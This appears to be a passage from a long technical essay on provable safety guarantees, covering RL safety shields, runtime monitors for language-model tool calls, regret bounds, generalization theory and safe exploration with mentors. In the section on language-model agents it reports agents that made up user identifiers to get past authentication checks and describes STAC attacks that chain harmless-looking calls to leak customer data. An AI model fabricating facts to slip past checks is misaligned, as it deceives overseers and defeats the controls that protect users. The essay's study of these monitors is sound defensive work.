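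*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner under an ideal filter can, in the long run, earn as much reward as the best controller that obeys the same safety limits. An ideal filter prevents every unsafe action and restricts the learner as little as possible. The safety limits themselves can still reduce reward, since a car that must not risk a crash will arrive later than one allowed to take that risk. Practical filters also reject some safe actions, as the wet-road filter does on a dry road.

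Filters seem to help most when a learner has little experience. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shielding for learning from fixed data sets. On a version of Pacman, the worst runs with a shield were better than the average run without one. With more data, the shielded and unshielded methods performed equally well. But in these tests every unsafe state carried a negative reward, so avoiding danger already raised the score.

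Some shields allow a small probability of harm. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on simulated agents crossing slippery ground next to lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping in.

The computation can be slow. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured training time on a pendulum, one of the simplest systems in control engineering. Projecting actions onto the edge of the safe set made training at least four times as long, and a form of masking took almost twice as long as projection. A more efficient program might reduce the difference.

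### What the engineers have to know

A filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the learned controller, so the same proof covers a network with ten weights or a trillion. The hard part is modeling the machine and its surroundings.

The computation needed for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a widely studied method, grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. Krasowski and colleagues report that the method becomes infeasible for more than four. A grid with 100 values for each quantity has 100 million points for four quantities, but 10²⁴ for the twelve that describe a drone's position, orientation and motion. Other methods scale better but can handle only certain shapes of safe set, or need a barrier function that may be hard to find. Designers can sometimes leave out quantities that don't affect safety, or use a simpler model and allow for larger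 disturbances, which makes the filter more cautious.

The filter also needs to know the current state. If a camera system reports a 42 m gap as 60 m, the filter lets the car accelerate. Krasowski and colleagues therefore say that engineers would have to verify the perception system as well. In many vehicles this system is a neural network, so the guarantee holds whatever the controller's weights are but still depends on the weights of the network that estimates the gap.

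Other people's behavior is harder to model than a car's brakes. If the model allowed for anything another driver could physically do, hardly any state on a busy road would count as safe. Engineers often settle for a weaker specification, such as *legal safety*, which doesn't count unavoidable collisions that others cause, so people may still get hurt even when the proof holds.

Engineers who aren't sure which model is right can sometimes prove safety for several at once. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer whose guarantee requires only that one of the candidate models is correct at all times. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict guarantee if the dynamics relevant to safety are known.

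In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system estimates a model of its environment from its own experience and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 training episodes. Such a shield can be badly wrong at the start, which is a serious problem if the system can't recover from its first mistake.

### Rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by making *tool calls*, such as a request to an airline's database to cancel a reservation. Since 2025, researchers have built filters that check each call against formal rules before it runs. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a payment above some amount might require the user's confirmation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a filter for rules about order, such as "authenticate before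 accessing data", that blocks violations while the model is still generating the call.

The induction from the car example also applies to tool calls. Let K be the set of tool-call histories that break no rule. The empty history is in K, and the fallback, blocking the call, leaves the history unchanged. If the filter allows a call only when the history with that call added is also in K, the agent never breaks a rule, whatever the language model proposes.

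*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a filter like this with planning. One of its airline rules allows a cancellation only after a call has confirmed that the passenger hasn't flown any part of that reservation. The language model first writes a plan in a restricted programming language. An automatic verifier checks that the plan can't get stuck and obeys every rule, and the model gets up to eight attempts to repair it. The agent then carries out the plan but may depart from it, so a monitor checks each call before it runs. If the monitor blocks a call, the plan provides an alternative.

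He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks. These are the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | No filter: completed | No filter: completed with no violation | SOTERIA: completed with no violation | Cost per task, no filter / SOTERIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline service (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 / $0.80 |
| Retail service (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 / $0.64 |
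| Toolathlon, long tasks with files and documents (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 / $0.43 |

SOTERIA had no violations with any of the four models. On the airline and retail tasks it cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as the same model with no filter, because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon it was cheaper, but Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer tasks than when it could break the rules.

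Verified plans alone didn't prevent violations. In a separate test on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations with verified plans and no monitor, and none with the monitor added. The plans mainly help the agent recover from a blocked call. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) studied designs that intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, and found that the agents often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks could raise success without elaborate plans, by stopping errors that would have corrupted a database and made the task impossible to finish.

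A filter can't make an agent act by blocking its calls. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires an agent that has written a file to read it back. SOTERIA's verifier checks that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and the system checks for unfinished duties at the end of the task. Doing nothing may also be a poor fallback. If an agent cancels a passenger's flight and the filter then blocks the new booking, the passenger is left without a flight even though the agent has broken no rule.

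The proof supports only one of the claims that someone relying on such a filter would want to make:

| Claim | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
| Every call that runs satisfies the formal rules | the induction, provided that the monitor works correctly and checks every call |
| The tools do what their descriptions promise | an assumption, which SOTERIA partly checks by comparing results with the descriptions |
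| The formal rules mean the same as the written policy | people reading both |
| Obeying the written policy prevents harm | tests and experience |

SOTERIA's score of zero violations is evidence mainly for the first claim, because the formal rules also define what counts as a violation. A monitor that perfectly enforced a wrong formula would still score zero. A language model drafted the rule sets, which contain 24, 33 and 41 formulas, and people checked them, which took a few hours for each set. He and colleagues report correcting wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones while auditing the results.

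Other systems try to reduce such errors. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model proposes rules, a solver searches for gaps and conflicts, and an administrator approves the result. The solver works with a fixed format for recording the circumstances of each call, so it can't find gaps involving circumstances the format omits.

A rule can also rely on false information. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models that made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. *NOMOS* (2026) guards against this by taking facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. These facts can still be wrong if the user lies or a tool reads an out-of-date database. The checks take microseconds and need no language model.

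Harm can also come from a series of calls that each look harmless. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a customer list and send emails can leak the list. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a set of attacks called STAC that work this way and succeed more than 90% of the time. SOTERIA's language can express formal rules about where a value came from, such as a rule that forbids putting customer data in an email. Someone still has to think of the rule, and it will also block emails that customers asked for unless it includes an exception.

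The laws of motion connect the car's actions to possible crashes, so a computer can find the dangerous sequences of actions itself. Nobody has comparable equations for what happens after an agent sends an email, publishes code or advises a patient. Proposals for *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which would extend this kind of proof to much more general systems, depend on someone building a world model that covers such effects.

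## What a learning rule guarantees on any data

Some learning rules have guarantees that hold even if an opponent picks the data to cause as many mistakes as possible. Unlike a safety filter's guarantee, which requires a model of the machine and its surroundings, these guarantees require no model of where the data come from. They limit how much worse the learner does than some alternative, such as the best of a thousand forecasters.

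### Choosing among forecasters

Suppose a hospital subscribes to N forecasting services that predict every evening whether it will run out of beds the next day. Each evening it follows one of them, and a day later it knows which services were right. Each service's *loss* for that day is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, though the theorem below allows any losses between 0 and 1. After T days, the hospital's regret is its own total loss minus the total loss of the best single service. If the hospital was wrong on 1,100 days and the best service on 1,000, its regret is 100.

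An opponent who can predict the hospital's choices can make the hospital's regret very large. Each day the opponent makes the chosen service wrong and all the others right, so the hospital is wrong on all T days. The N services make T errors in total, so the best one makes at most T/N. The hospital has to choose at random to avoid this.

The *Hedge* algorithm, or exponential weights, gives each service the weight e^(−ηL), where L is the service's total loss so far and η is a positive number called the learning rate. The hospital then picks a service with probability proportional to its weight. For example, if η is ln 2 (about 0.69), each error halves a service's weight. Three services that have made 0, 1 and 3 errors have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/8, so the hospital follows them with probabilities of about 62%, 31% and 8%.

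### Deriving the bound

The proof tracks W, the sum of all the weights. It starts at N, because every weight starts at 1. On a day when service i has probability p_i and loss ℓ_i, W is multiplied by the sum of all the terms p_i e^(−ηℓ_i). Let m be the hospital's expected loss that day, which is the sum of the terms p_iℓ_i. A standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma implies that W is multiplied by at most e^(−ηm + η²/8). If M is the sum of these expected losses over all T days, then at the end

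W ≤ N e^(−ηM + η²T/8)

W also includes the weight of the best service. If that service's total loss is L*, then W is at least e^(−ηL*). Combining the two inequalities and taking logarithms gives

M − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

If η is very small, Hedge takes a long time to drop bad services, and the ln N term is large. If η is large, Hedge overreacts to single days, and the other term is large. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the terms equal, and the bound becomes

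M − L* ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this version to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses a simpler inequality to prove a bound twice as large.

With 1,000 services and 10,000 days, the expected regret is at most about 186, or 0.019 a day. With a million services, it would be at most 263. If the number of days quadruples, the bound on total regret doubles and the bound on regret per day halves.

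These figures are averages over Hedge's random choices, so an unlucky hospital could do worse. If the opponent fixes all the losses in advance, the choices are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a 99% chance that the actual regret is at most 338.

The derivation assumes only that the losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the opponent sets them without seeing the day's random choice. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) states the bound for an opponent who generates all the rewards beforehand, and notes that it holds for every sequence that might result. The formula for η uses T, but a hospital that doesn't know T in advance can lower η as the days pass. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), this gives regret of the same order at every T.

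No algorithm can guarantee regret much below Hedge's upper bound against every opponent. Seldin's example is an opponent who sets every loss by flipping a fair coin, so any algorithm is wrong on half the days on average. With 1,000 services and 10,000 days, an algorithm makes 5,000 errors on average, while the luckiest service makes about 4,838. The expected regret is therefore about 162. As N and T grow, this unavoidable regret approaches √(T ln N / 2), the same formula as Hedge's upper bound.

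### What low regret doesn't rule out

If every service is wrong every day, Hedge is wrong every day too, and its regret is zero. If the best service is wrong on 40% of days, the bound guarantees only that the hospital is wrong on at most 41.9% of days. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the hospital has some reason to think at least one service is good.

The best service might also change. Suppose one of two services is always right for the first 5,000 days and always wrong for the next 5,000, while the other does the reverse. Each makes 5,000 errors. Hedge learns to follow the first service and continues to do so for almost all of the second half, because that service still has fewer total errors. Hedge therefore also makes about 5,000 errors, so its regret is close to zero, although switching services at the right moment would have avoided every error.

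Hedge also needs to know how every service would have done. A doctor who chooses between two treatments sees only the result of the one the patient received. Seldin describes a rule for this problem called UCB1. It tries each treatment once, then always picks the one with the highest value of

average success so far + √(3 ln t / 2n)

where t is the number of the current patient and n is how many patients have had that treatment. The square root is large for treatments with few trials, so the rule keeps going back to them. If the treatments work for 60% and 40% of patients, the theorem implies that at most about 1,386 of 10,000 patients, on average, get the worse one. This result is less general than Hedge's because it assumes independent patients and fixed success rates.

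A sum of losses can hide how serious the harm is. A regret of 186 could mean 186 days with too few beds or, in another application, 186 deaths. Both theorems also assume that what the learner does today doesn't affect the losses its choices would bring tomorrow, which is false when an action can't be undone.

### Training error and true error

Hedge learns while it is in use, but more often developers fit a model to a fixed sample and then deploy it. Each rule that training could produce, such as a network with one setting of θ, is a *hypothesis*, and the set of all these rules is the *hypothesis class*.

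Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between measured and true error for a model that someone chose before seeing the test patients. It doesn't cover the error on the training data, because training picks a model that does well on those data. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by having many archers shoot once each and picking the one with the best shot. If enough of the archers are poor, one of them will probably have a lucky shot. Similarly, if a million diagnostic rules each diagnose 20 patients by coin flip, there is about a 61% chance that at least one rule gets every diagnosis right.

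A larger sample solves the problem. For one hypothesis and n independent patients, the chance of a gap of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to any of H hypotheses is at most the sum of their separate chances, or 2He^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2H/δ) / (2ε²)

For a million hypotheses, a gap of 0.05 and 95% confidence, n is about 3,500 patients. A single hypothesis would need 738, so a million times as many hypotheses require less than five times as much data.

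This is called *uniform convergence*. It covers every hypothesis in the class at once, so it doesn't matter how someone chooses among them. In *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to algorithms with adjustable settings, such as optimization programs, some of which have over a hundred. The paper's bounds hold whether a person or another program tunes the settings, and even if the settings can take infinitely many values, provided that performance depends on them in a sufficiently simple way.

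The hospital knows the 5-point gap before it collects any data, but it has to measure the training error. If the chosen model is wrong for 48% of the 3,500 training patients, the theorem still holds, and the model is probably wrong for at least 43% of all patients.

The bound also requires independent samples from the population the model will be used on. A hundred records from each of 35 patients are not 3,500 independent samples, and a bound based on samples from the general population doesn't apply to patients in a maternity unit.

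Kosoy raises a more serious version of this problem in her interview with Petillo. She thinks defending against dangerous AI would take systems that build models of the world and make long-term plans better than people can. To do this, a model trained to imitate people would have to work far outside its training data. She considers it extremely unclear whether current algorithms could do so and still behave as intended. Uniform convergence doesn't settle this, because it compares error rates only on the distribution that produced the sample.

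### How much data a network needs

A network with k weights, each stored in 16 bits, has a finite number of possible settings, 2^(16k). For a gap of 0.05, the formula therefore requires roughly 2,200 samples per weight. The 37-parameter network that predicted reoffending would need about 83,000 samples, and a network with a billion weights would need about 2.2 trillion.

Mathematicians usually treat weights as real numbers, which makes the hypothesis class infinite, so the formula gives no answer. Some networks do need unlimited data. Consider a classifier with one weight that answers "yes" if sin(θx) is positive. For any n, there are n values of x such that, for each possible pattern of answers, some θ produces it, because a larger θ makes the curve oscillate faster. The classifier can therefore memorize any labels for those values, so fitting them is no evidence that it will get anything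 else right. By contrast, a classifier that answers "yes" if x > θ can't answer "yes" for 1 and "no" for 2.

The largest number of examples that a class can label in every possible way is its *VC dimension*. If this is finite, older theorems turn it into a limit on how many samples the class needs. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, prove that it is finite for a very wide family of networks. For yes-or-no questions, the gap between training error and true error is at most ε for every θ at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples is at least

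C(K + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

C is the same for all networks and K depends only on the architecture. Neither depends on the distribution of the data or on how large the weights become. A similar result holds for networks that predict numbers, if the loss is bounded.

The theorem requires every layer to use "tame" operations, meaning that any set of real numbers defined with them consists of finitely many points and intervals. This excludes sin x over the whole number line, because it is positive on infinitely many separate intervals. Kratsios and colleagues show that the usual parts of modern networks satisfy this condition, including ReLU, attention and the routing in mixture-of-experts models. The sine waves that many transformers use to mark token positions are allowed because the number of positions is limited. The theorem covers transformers for texts of a fixed length, and recurrent networks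 only up to a fixed number of steps.

Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity can't help anyone choose between standard architectures, since they all have it. I would add that for networks on real computers, which have finitely many settings, the simple counting argument already showed that sample complexity is finite. A much smaller number than 2.2 trillion would be more useful, but the new theorem gives no values for K. It also doesn't show that training will find a good θ, or that one exists.

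A bound that holds for all distributions may have to be weak for large networks. The norm-bounded network that learned random labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs had zero training error, but with ten categories it would be wrong on about 90% of new photographs with random labels. Such a bound has to cover this case, so for that architecture and number of photographs it can't guarantee a gap much below 90 percentage points, even when the labels are real.

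### Which solution gradient descent finds

Many settings of θ may fit the training data perfectly, and a bound that holds for every θ has to cover the worst of them. A theorem about which θ the learning rule reaches could be more useful to developers. Such theorems exist for *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest.

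A linear classifier with weights w outputs "yes" for an input x if w·x is positive. A data set is *linearly separable* if some w classifies every example correctly, in which case infinitely many do. The *margin* of a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent on a standard classification loss tends towards the classifier with the largest margin, although the loss has no margin term. This holds for every linearly separable data set and every starting point if the steps are small enough.

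For example, suppose there are two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the right answer for both is "yes". Any w with two positive entries classifies them correctly, and the margin is largest when w₂ is twice w₁. With an exponential loss, gradient descent minimizes

e^(−w₁) + e^(−w₂/2)

The loss falls towards zero as both weights grow but never reaches it, so the weights grow forever. If training starts from (0, 0) and takes very small steps, the weights at time t (the number of steps times the step size) are w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = 2 ln(1 + t/4).

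| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.41 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 1.70 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 24.9 | 1.80 | 0.000005 |

The ratio approaches 2, but very slowly. Soudry and colleagues proved that such slow convergence is typical. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the distance from the best direction usually shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. They suggest that the slow change in direction is why it can help to keep training a model that already classifies every training example correctly.

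The theorem holds because the loss on an example falls exponentially as w·x grows. An example with w·x = 10 contributes a gradient about 22,000 times as large as an equally long example with w·x = 20. In the long run only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and w becomes a sum of positive multiples of them. For a linear classifier, only the direction with the largest margin has this property. A third example at (5, 0) would change the early path of the weights but not their final direction.

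*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects this theorem to performance on new data. Standard bounds give a low true error for classifiers with a large margin, so the theorem can explain why gradient descent picks a classifier that works well when many others fit the same data. But the largest possible margin depends on the data and may still be small.

Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular learning rule that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, can lead to a different solution than gradient descent. With squared error instead of a classification loss, if many solutions fit the data exactly, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero finds the one with the smallest weights.

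Much less is certain for deep networks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports that the same result holds for deep *linear* networks, which have several layers but no activation functions, so they can compute only linear functions. Soudry and colleagues extend their result to training one layer of a deep network under restrictive conditions. In a nonlinear network, several directions can meet the conditions that pick out the largest margin in the linear case, and some of them may have a small margin. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved in 2019 that for some nonlinear networks, including ReLU networks without biases, training in very small steps approaches directions that meet these conditions once the loss is low enough, but this doesn't show that training reaches the largest margin.

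*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, presents the maximum-margin theorem as a result about linear classification. Kosoy told Petillo that theorists had explained some very simple cases, such as networks with two or three layers, but were not close to a full answer. Many functions fit a large language model's training data, and as far as I can tell, nobody can yet deduce which one the model will learn.

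### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* can seem to rule out all of these guarantees. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and predicts whether it will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible sequences of outcomes. Whatever rule the person uses, one outcome each morning makes the prediction right and the other makes it wrong, so each sequence gives a different pattern of right and wrong predictions. Every rule therefore makes no errors in one sequence, one error in each of three sequences, two errors in each of another three, and three errors in the remaining one. Averaged over all eight, every rule is wrong half the time.

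David Wolpert, who proved theorems like this for machine learning in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, even absurd ones such as "anti-cross-validation". In *cross-validation*, researchers train several models on part of the data and keep the one that does best on the rest, whereas in anti-cross-validation they keep the one that does worst. Wolpert argues that nobody can prove cross-validation is better without assuming something about the world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he accepts that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, and infers that scientists must be assuming that some truths are more likely than others.

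Critics replied that the average gives every history the same probability, which amounts to assuming that fair coin flips decide whether the oatmeal is tasty. Under that assumption, even a hundred tasty mornings are no evidence about the next one, so it isn't surprising that all learning methods are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert needed to justify this assumption and didn't.

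A weaker version of the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rely on an average over all possible problems. It says that for every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In a textbook version, if an algorithm sees at most half of the possible cases, there is a distribution on which its expected error rate is above 25%, although another algorithm makes no errors. No algorithm can therefore learn everything that is learnable, which fits Hume's point that logic alone can't establish what will happen.

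Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that most standard learning methods take a chosen hypothesis class as input along with the data, so it is reasonable to ask only that a method do nearly as well as possible with that class. Picking the hypothesis with the fewest training errors meets this standard. With H hypotheses and n independent samples, its expected true error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class by at most √(ln H / 2n). For a million hypotheses and 3,500 samples, that is 4.4 percentage points, whatever the distribution. Picking the hypothesis with the *most* training errors gives an expected true error within the same margin of the worst hypothesis in the class.

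The same argument applies to a simple form of cross-validation that trains each method on half the data and compares the resulting models on the other half. If researchers use 1,000 samples to choose among 100 methods this way, the chosen model's expected error is at most 6.8 percentage points above that of the method that does best on average after training on 500 samples.

Hedge's guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems for the same reason. When the outcomes are coin flips, Hedge is wrong half the time, like every other algorithm, but its regret is still within the bound.

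*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that these methods have a model-relative justification but no absolute one. Someone still has to give a reason, which will depend on experience, for thinking that the class contains a good hypothesis. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that the guarantees assume independent samples from one distribution, which is itself a claim about the world.

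They consider deep learning a harder case because it is difficult to separate the learning method from the hypothesis class. A large network can represent so many functions that a guarantee relative to all of them may be worthless with the data available. Training probably favors a much smaller set of functions that happens to suit real problems. Kosoy told Petillo that nobody has a mathematical description of that set, so nobody can yet state a more useful guarantee relative to it.

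## Learning when a mistake cannot be undone

In the forecasting example, Hedge's bound allows the hospital 186 more errors than the best service over 10,000 days. Suppose that each error has a 1% chance of closing the hospital for good, and that the best service makes no errors. The chance of surviving 186 errors is 0.99¹⁸⁶, or about 15%. Over 40,000 days the bound allows 372 errors, which is half the error rate, but the chance of surviving them all is about 2%.

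A *trap* is a state from which no later action can recover the lost value, such as a closed hospital, a crashed car or a dead patient. Where there are traps, a low average loss is not enough, and a learner can't guarantee even that without further assumptions.

### Two buttons

A machine has a left button and a right button, and a learner must press one of them every minute. In one possible world, the left button destroys the machine and the right button earns a reward of 1. In the other, the effects are swapped. Before its first press, the learner observes the same things in both worlds.

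Any learning rule presses left first with some probability p, so it destroys the machine with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. In that world the expected regret over T minutes is at least T/2, so the average regret per minute never falls below 1/2. More computing power wouldn't help, because the first informative observation comes only after the first press.

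*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses essentially this example to show that low regret can be impossible even when there are only two candidate environments and the learner has a full description of both.

Most theorems about regret avoid the problem by assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual ways of doing this. Some theorems assume that the learner returns to the start after each attempt, or that it can get from any state to any other. Others compare the learner only with what the best policy would earn in the situation the learner is already in. Once the machine is destroyed, both buttons earn nothing, so by this standard the learner has no further regret and counts as a success.

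### Why thorough exploration ends badly

A designer might settle for a weaker standard. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every world a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could still get from its current situation. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard because nothing it could do would get it more reward.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even asymptotic optimality is dangerous. If the true world offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1, any event you can name either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself *incapacitated*, because it has lost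 so much control. An autopilot that could no longer crash the plane, for example, would have lost most of its control over the plane.

The proof of the strong version is roughly this. Suppose an agent presses a suspicious button 50 times and then stops. There is a computable world that would have looked the same so far, but where the 51st press brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that never pressed again would stay far from optimal in that world, which contradicts the assumption that it becomes optimal in every computable world. So it must press again, and the same argument applies to the 52nd press. As long as opportunities keep arising, the agent tries everything infinitely often. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 0.004%.

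The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents that explore enough to become optimal everywhere. Designers can drop that requirement. AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes its expected reward over all computable worlds, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring when the likely gain no longer seems worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, even though such an agent may miss a large reward.

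### Asking a mentor

Children can learn in a dangerous world because adults keep them from mistakes they couldn't recover from. Several researchers have given learning algorithms a similar source of help, usually called a mentor or advisor.

In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the learner can let an advisor choose the next action and watch what the advisor does. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that in every state it has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. There are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and one hypothesis is true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor's habits.

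The learner regularly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it. It drops hypotheses whose probability has become very low. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in that state. If so, it delegates to the advisor.

In the two-button example, the learner starts with one hypothesis under which the advisor never presses left and a second under which the advisor never presses right. Either button could be fatal as far as the learner knows, so it delegates to the advisor. If the advisor presses right, the second hypothesis is false, and the learner can press right by itself from then on without asking again.

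Kosoy proves bounds that depend on H, the number of steps the learner effectively plans ahead. Regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of requests grows roughly in proportion to H^(1/4). If H becomes 10,000 times larger, the learner makes about 10 times as many requests, and the bound on its regret per step falls to a tenth. The learner can also do better than its advisor, who needs to choose the best action only occasionally.

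The bounds get much worse as the number of hypotheses N grows, because the worst-case regret bound contains a factor of N^(3/2). For a million hypotheses, that factor is a billion. Even with all the other factors set to 1, the bound is trivial until H exceeds 10³⁶ steps.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter removed the limit on the number of states. Their agent, Mentee, considers all computable worlds and a countable set of possible mentors. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from watching. Since it starts with only a finite amount to learn, the probability that it defers falls to zero, and in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but the theorem doesn't show that Mentee is safe overall, because it can still generalize badly and enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

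They tested a simplified version in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor and deferred to the mentor in only about 7% of steps.

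### Knowing when a situation is unfamiliar

A real learner may never see exactly the same situation twice, so it has to judge whether the mentor's earlier answers still apply. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They define regret as the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, minus the learner's, and want it to approach zero as the number of steps grows. This is much stricter than requiring a low average.

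They first show that if a learner asks the mentor for help on an ever smaller share of steps, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. This means the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe, although the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and divide the range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two buttons is safe, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help with the others. Pressing the wrong button carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe in the middle of a section, falling to zero at its edges. A learner that faces a million random situations and asks 1,000 questions gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about half of these, so it presses the wrong button about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

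To get a positive result, Plaut, Zhu and Russell add two premises:

- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. For example, the class may have a finite VC dimension, provided that the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places.
- The mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. If the mentor's action in situation x′ is used in situation x instead of the mentor's action there, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. They call this *local generalization*.

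The algorithm runs a version of Hedge on the mentor's possible policies. It asks the mentor some questions at random to give Hedge feedback. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action that Hedge now proposes. Hedge limits how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. The total danger is at most the product of these two limits, and with the right distance threshold it shrinks to zero as the number of steps T grows.

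If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on requests grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from logarithms and constants. For a million steps, this comes to 100,000 requests when n is 1, about 720,000 when n is 10, and about 966,000 when n is 100. The share of steps with a request falls toward zero as T grows, but a learner with a camera, for which n is large, would need help almost all the time for far longer than anyone could wait. The algorithm is also slow, because it updates a weight for every candidate policy. With n = 1, a million steps and a VC dimension of 10, the proof allows for up to 10⁵⁶ candidate policies.

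A surgical robot that never operates is safe but useless, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the method to learners that must also earn rewards in a world with traps and infinitely many states. They measure regret by comparing the learner's whole run with the mentor's run from the same starting point, so it includes the reward lost by falling into a trap. They prove that regret and the number of requests both grow more slowly than T, and believe this may be the first proof of its kind for an unknown environment without resets. The learner never observes its rewards or the probability of catastrophe, so its safety bound holds simultaneously for every pattern of danger that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses this to derive a guarantee of high reward from the guarantee of avoiding catastrophe.

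Local generalization can fail if the learner measures similarity badly. Suppose a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless but the risk of cancer jumps just above that size. A learner that compares spots only by size will treat a 3.1 mm spot as familiar. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the situations would place the two spots far apart, and that the learner needs only a detector for unfamiliar situations, not the full description. Building a detector that notices every dangerous difference is still hard, and the theorem doesn't show that a given detector does so.

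### Pessimism about the world

A learner can also protect itself by being pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers its models of the world from most to least probable, stopping when their combined probability exceeds a chosen fraction β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose reward is highest under the worst of these models. The agent lets a mentor choose the action when every policy has a worst-case value of zero, or when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better.

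In the two-button example, a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps both worlds on its list. Each button then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent asks the mentor.

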